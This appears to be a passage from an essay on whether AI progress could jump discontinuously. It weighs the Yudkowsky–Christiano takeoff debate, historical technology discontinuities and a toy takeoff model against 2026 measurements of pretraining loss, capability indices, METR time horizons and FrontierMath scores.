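Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is the human species. Chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain machinery as humans, but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. The essay also makes a comparison that it calls very forced. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor seven million years ago, out of about 500 million years of animal evolution, and the same fraction of the history of AI research is about one year.

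Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. Traits that evolution selects for tend to change gradually, but other traits can change very fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy gain for long.

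How much intelligence helps an animal also depends on how the animal lives. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman cites claims that IQ has a correlation of 0.6 or more with success among scientists and doctors, but only about 0.2 in simple manual work. He suggests that the link is weaker still for animals that graze or have no hands. AI Impacts suggests that humans may have succeeded more because of language and shared inventions, which let a group accumulate knowledge, than because of a great advantage in individual intelligence.

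Yudkowsky accepts that AI developers are selecting for something different than evolution did, but doesn't think this affects his argument. A fairly small set of genetic changes turned a brain suited to making hand axes into one that could also design a nuclear reactor, so such designs exist and AI researchers could come across one. He also argues that if larger brains brought steady returns, dinosaurs should have evolved them first, because extra brain tissue adds relatively little to a big animal's energy needs. Christiano doesn't think evolution reliably finds such improvements. Birds are very intelligent for the size and energy use of their brains, and primates never evolved anything as compact.

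None of this is evidence of a valley, because Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require any of our ancestors to have been less fit than the generation before, and nobody in the dispute offers evidence that they were. Human evolution does show that a gradual change can have a sudden effect on an ability that wasn't selected for, and this partly applies to AI. Pretraining trains models to predict text, so other abilities appear as side effects, much as science did in humans. But developers then test the models and decide what to build next partly by how useful those models are, and evolution had no comparable step.

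### Useless precursors and large prizes

AI Impacts mentions only in passing the argument closest to the valley picture, which is that AGI might have no more useful precursors than a word processor does. Its reply to a broader version of the argument also applies here. An important new technology usually serves a purpose that people were already pursuing in other ways. An unfinished word processor would have been useless, but people were already producing documents with typewriters, and the finished word processor had to compete with those. A sudden jump in word processing therefore need not be a jump in people's overall ability to produce documents. For AGI, the corresponding broader measure could be the ability to turn resources into profit. AI Impacts also points out that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, humans already show that lesser versions can work.

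Even when a technology improves gradually, its value may jump when it crosses a threshold. A boat that can sail almost to the next island is no use for getting there. AI Impacts responds to this argument with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. If existing guns fire at only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will spend heavily to reach 500, up to the point where the new gun costs nearly a hundred times as much. The new gun is then far more useful but also far more expensive, so buyers don't see a jump in value for money.

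The same reasoning suggests that investors will pay for precursors that are useless on their own. If a finished system would be worth $100 billion and has a 20% chance of working, investors can justify spending up to $20 billion on it, even if the prototypes earn nothing. But this requires that investors know roughly where the threshold is and that more spending can reach it. Investment would do little to smooth progress across a threshold that no one expected.

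A bigger limitation, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that investment smooths the value people get for their money but not technical performance. The speed of the bullets still jumps from 100 to 500 metres per second. Someone worried about what an AI system could do in a cyberattack would care about its performance, regardless of what it cost to build.

AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large discontinuity convincing, given how rare such jumps are in other technologies, but left the question open.

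### A toy model of a search that widens

niplav (2020), in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, built a simulation in which valleys really do cause jumps. Each point on a grid stands for a possible AI design, and its height is how good that design is at searching for better ones. The grids had between one and eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. A program normally used to draw artificial mountain ranges set the heights.

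The simulated AI starts at a random point in a space of designs. Its intelligence is the height of its current point multiplied by its resources, which grow by 0.1% each round. Each round, it first moves one step to the highest neighbouring point, if that is higher than its current one. It then examines every point within a certain distance and moves straight to the highest. In one dimension, that distance is the square of its intelligence. In general, doubling its intelligence roughly quadruples the number of points it can examine.

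Suppose the AI is on a one-dimensional peak of height 100 and its resources are at their starting value of 1. It can see 10,000 positions in each direction. If the nearest higher point is 12,000 positions away, the AI's intelligence has to reach about 110 before it can see that point, which takes 91 rounds of resource growth. It then crosses the valley in a single round. If the new peak has a height of 200, the AI's intelligence doubles and it can see about 48,000 positions in each direction, so it may immediately see an even higher peak.

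niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, for 2,048 rounds each. Nine runs had at least one jump after the first round, and one of those jumps multiplied the AI's intelligence by about 16. Jumps seemed to be later and larger on bigger grids, but with one run per grid this is only a hint.

The jumps come from the rules for the wider search. Hill-climbing adds almost nothing, as niplav notes, because the wider search already covers the neighbouring points. If the search distance stayed fixed, an AI on the highest peak within that distance would stay there, and its intelligence would grow only with its resources. If it could search the whole grid from the start, it would jump only once, in the first round. The model also lets the AI examine any number of designs in one round without using extra resources. Only the width of a valley matters, not its depth, because the AI never has to become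 any of the designs in between. Someone who knew the distance to the next peak could calculate when the jump would happen, which is impossible for a barrier that a learner crosses by chance.

niplav considers the grid itself the biggest weakness, because the space of possible algorithms is nothing like a finite grid and is probably closer to an endlessly branching tree. The heights are a separate concern. niplav expects most real designs to be useless and a very few to be extremely good, whereas the mountain-drawing program sets heights that are close together and rarely zero. The model also contains a single AI, with one number for everything it can do, so there are no other skills or competing systems to average out its jumps.

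## The record of technology and of recent AI progress

AI Impacts has searched the history of technology for jumps. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused one, and measured 38 trends, from the height of the tallest structure to the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. They scored each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken on the past trend, which they extended as a straight line or an exponential.

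*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of where past progress would have taken it. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Five other events clearly put a trend between 10 and 100 years ahead. Another 48 appeared to put one at least ten years ahead, but those trends were too short or noisy to extrapolate with confidence.

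Large, clear jumps occurred in 32% of the trends and made up 14% of all the progress in them. There was about one such jump per thousand years of trend. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because people had suggested many of these trends because they looked jumpy.

The size of a jump depends on the assumed shape of the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of one assumed trend. But British warships had been growing at an increasing rate, and against that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

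Jumps were also more common where improving the measured feature wasn't the main aim. Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps of any size per trend for single product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for other trends. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, since it was inaccurate and served mainly to frighten Parisians.

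### Whether a worse stage came first

The 1919 flight across the Atlantic averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and AI Impacts (2015) scores it as a jump of 351 years. For the previous sixteen years, planes were worse than ships for crossing the ocean because they could not make the trip. But their speed and range both improved step by step, without planes having to get worse first. Once their range was long enough, sixteen years of gains in speed applied to ocean crossings all at once.

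Something similar happened with missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it starts fast. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing takes about 7,000 knots, when planes in the 1950s flew at a few hundred. The first missile with enough range, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, therefore had to break the speed record by a huge margin. It reached about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that someone who had followed the speed of shorter-range rockets could have predicted this.

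Nuclear weapons come closer to a real valley, in which intermediate designs are worse than the original. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. At the old pace of one doubling every 500 years, reaching that strength would have taken some 5,600 more years. A piece of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction does not explode, so an engineer who gradually replaced a bomb's TNT with uranium would have made the bomb weaker until it held enough uranium to sustain one.

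Nobody had to build those weaker bombs. Physicists knew roughly what a working bomb would do, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 money to develop one. They could also measure their progress. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers to the first reactor, and extrapolated to the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. Military planners who knew only the strength of existing explosives had no such warning. Whether there was a jump also depends on the measure, because Grace found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

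### Why overtaking usually makes a bend

In the earlier example of two competing methods, the best available score rose faster without jumping if people switched when the methods were level, and jumped if they switched late. Planes and liners show both outcomes. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, which liners did not match until about 1909. Grace notes that if the plane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, and the record would have started to rise faster without jumping. But it could fly only a few hundred feet.

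If something keeps the new technology out of use for d years after the crossing, the jump when it finally arrives is about

$$d\,\frac{b-a}{a}$$

years of progress at the old rate, where a is the old technology's yearly gain and b is the new one's. The score of 351 years implies that liners were gaining about 0.22 knots a year, while planes gained about 5. With a delay of 16 years, the formula gives a jump of nearly 350 years. Each year that planes lacked the range added about 22 years to it.

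Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1986, for example, physicists discovered the first of a new family of ceramic superconductors. It superconducted at up to about 30 kelvin, barely above the trend. A related material discovered the next year did so at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

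### When neural networks trailed

Neural networks also performed worse than other methods for years. In the 2000s, most researchers working on recognising objects in photographs designed features, such as edges at particular angles, by hand and gave them to a simpler learning method. With the small datasets of the time, this usually worked better than a deep network.

In the contest based on the far larger ImageNet dataset, the winning systems of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features. They were wrong 28% and 26% of the time when allowed five guesses per photograph. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate to 16%. This was a turning point for the field, but Grace puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. The winning error rate fell by about 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, so AlexNet's 9.4-point drop equaled nearly four years of progress at that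 rate. This estimate is rough because the trend is based on only two earlier winners.

Neural networks went through a worse intermediate stage, when a laboratory with a few thousand photographs had good reason to avoid them. But the field as a whole could keep using its best method while a few groups worked on networks. Those groups also had some successes, such as a network that read handwritten cheques for American banks in the 1990s. Networks lacked data and computing power, much as planes had lacked range. The data and computing power became available largely for other reasons, as people put photographs online and bought graphics chips for video games.

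Progress in computer chess, the other AI trend in the investigation, was so smooth that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on some of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. The loss is given in log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% would score 1.04.

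According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. These falling scores mean that the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the 13 models in the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss, which meet in February 2026. Before then, the loss fell by 0.022 per year. Afterwards it fell by 0.156 per year, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a rate four to ten times as fast, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

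The loss trend seems to have changed slope rather than jumped. The fit alone can't establish this, because two lines that meet cannot show a jump. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes improvement across several models, from GPT-5.3 through GPT-6.2 to an unreleased OpenAI model. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By November 2026 the loss was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. Even if a single model had made the whole gain, it would fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, though ten years is a long time in AI.

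The new rate still matters for forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The cause of the steep slope is disputed. Cotra and Denain consider several hypotheses, but in a forum comment (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), gw objects that they omit the most ordinary one. By gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the slope is partly the result of OpenAI catching up after a stall.

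Two other observations fit this account. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Some of the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 therefore only brought it back to a level the company had already reached. According to Techkoll, METR points out that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

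Part of the bend could also come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Splitting a passage into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. For example, a passage with a total loss of 910 has a loss per token of 0.91 when split into 1,000 tokens, but 1.01 when split into 900. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects some kind of artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

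### Capability indices and time horizons

Benchmark scores show no similar bend at the same time, though one might be expected if the loss fell so much faster. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either of two broad measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI and METR's own index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

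Such indices put models on a common scale even when the models took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. If models A and B took one test and B and C took another, A and C can be compared through B's results.

METR tentatively suggests that the mismatch arises because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Improving this ability can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise stresses that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss.

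Progress on the index itself sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast. Laboratories began training models to reason at length at roughly the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change in three of four measures. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

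Splitting the index by company shows another case of overtaking. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster before its speed-up, so afterwards it overtook OpenAI. The best available score then followed Anthropic's steeper line. Each company sped up once, but the combined curve could make it look as if the whole field had sped up twice.

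METR separately estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic had reached the gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. With so few models, the data don't clearly show whether progress only sped up or also jumped.

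METR also publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an early 2026 update, reports that horizons were doubling about every three and a half months among recent models, compared with seven months in METR's first estimate. That is growth of about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI estimates a smaller speed-up, of 40% from October 2024.

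METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its estimates of individual models' time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

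The time-horizon scale itself can also create a jump. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A small improvement in that range can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger improvement.

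### Intermediate scores on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. There were scores in between, so those two results alone make AI's progress in research-level mathematics look more sudden than it was.

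| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved for each one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | 0.05 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0.23 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 0.45 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41 |

The last column is a better guide to the pace than the percentage, because the percentage has to flatten out near 0 and 100. The value in that column doubled about every two months until January 2026 and about every five weeks after that. At the earlier pace, the score in September would have been about 88%, so a forecaster in January could have expected most of the rise despite the speed-up. Part of the speed-up may come from the revision, since no model can get full marks on a test with faulty problems. The early figures are also rough, because each of the tier's fifty or so problems is worth about two points.

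The total rose in steps, but these scores don't show how models came to solve any particular problem. A model may have made partial progress on a problem for months before solving it, or made none until it suddenly solved it.

### What the curves leave out

A curve of the best results so far can never fall, so it doesn't show whether progress passed through worse designs. If every advance had begun with a design that did worse, the curve would stay flat and then rise. It would look the same if researchers had been busy with something else, as OpenAI apparently was with pretraining. Comparing the loss of finished models has the same limitation, because it uses only each model's loss at the end of training and would miss a rise halfway through.

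Other steps are hidden because some models are never released. METR's graph of Anthropic's progress includes some unreleased models, and dprkay points out two that seem to be different versions of models the public already had. They differ from the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Someone outside the company would have seen only one version of each model, and so a larger step to the next model. OpenAI's record, which covers 13 models in about four years, also leaves out the experiments OpenAI used to decide how to build them. A researcher would need OpenAI's training logs and abandoned designs to find out whether performance had to get worse before it got better in any of those experiments.
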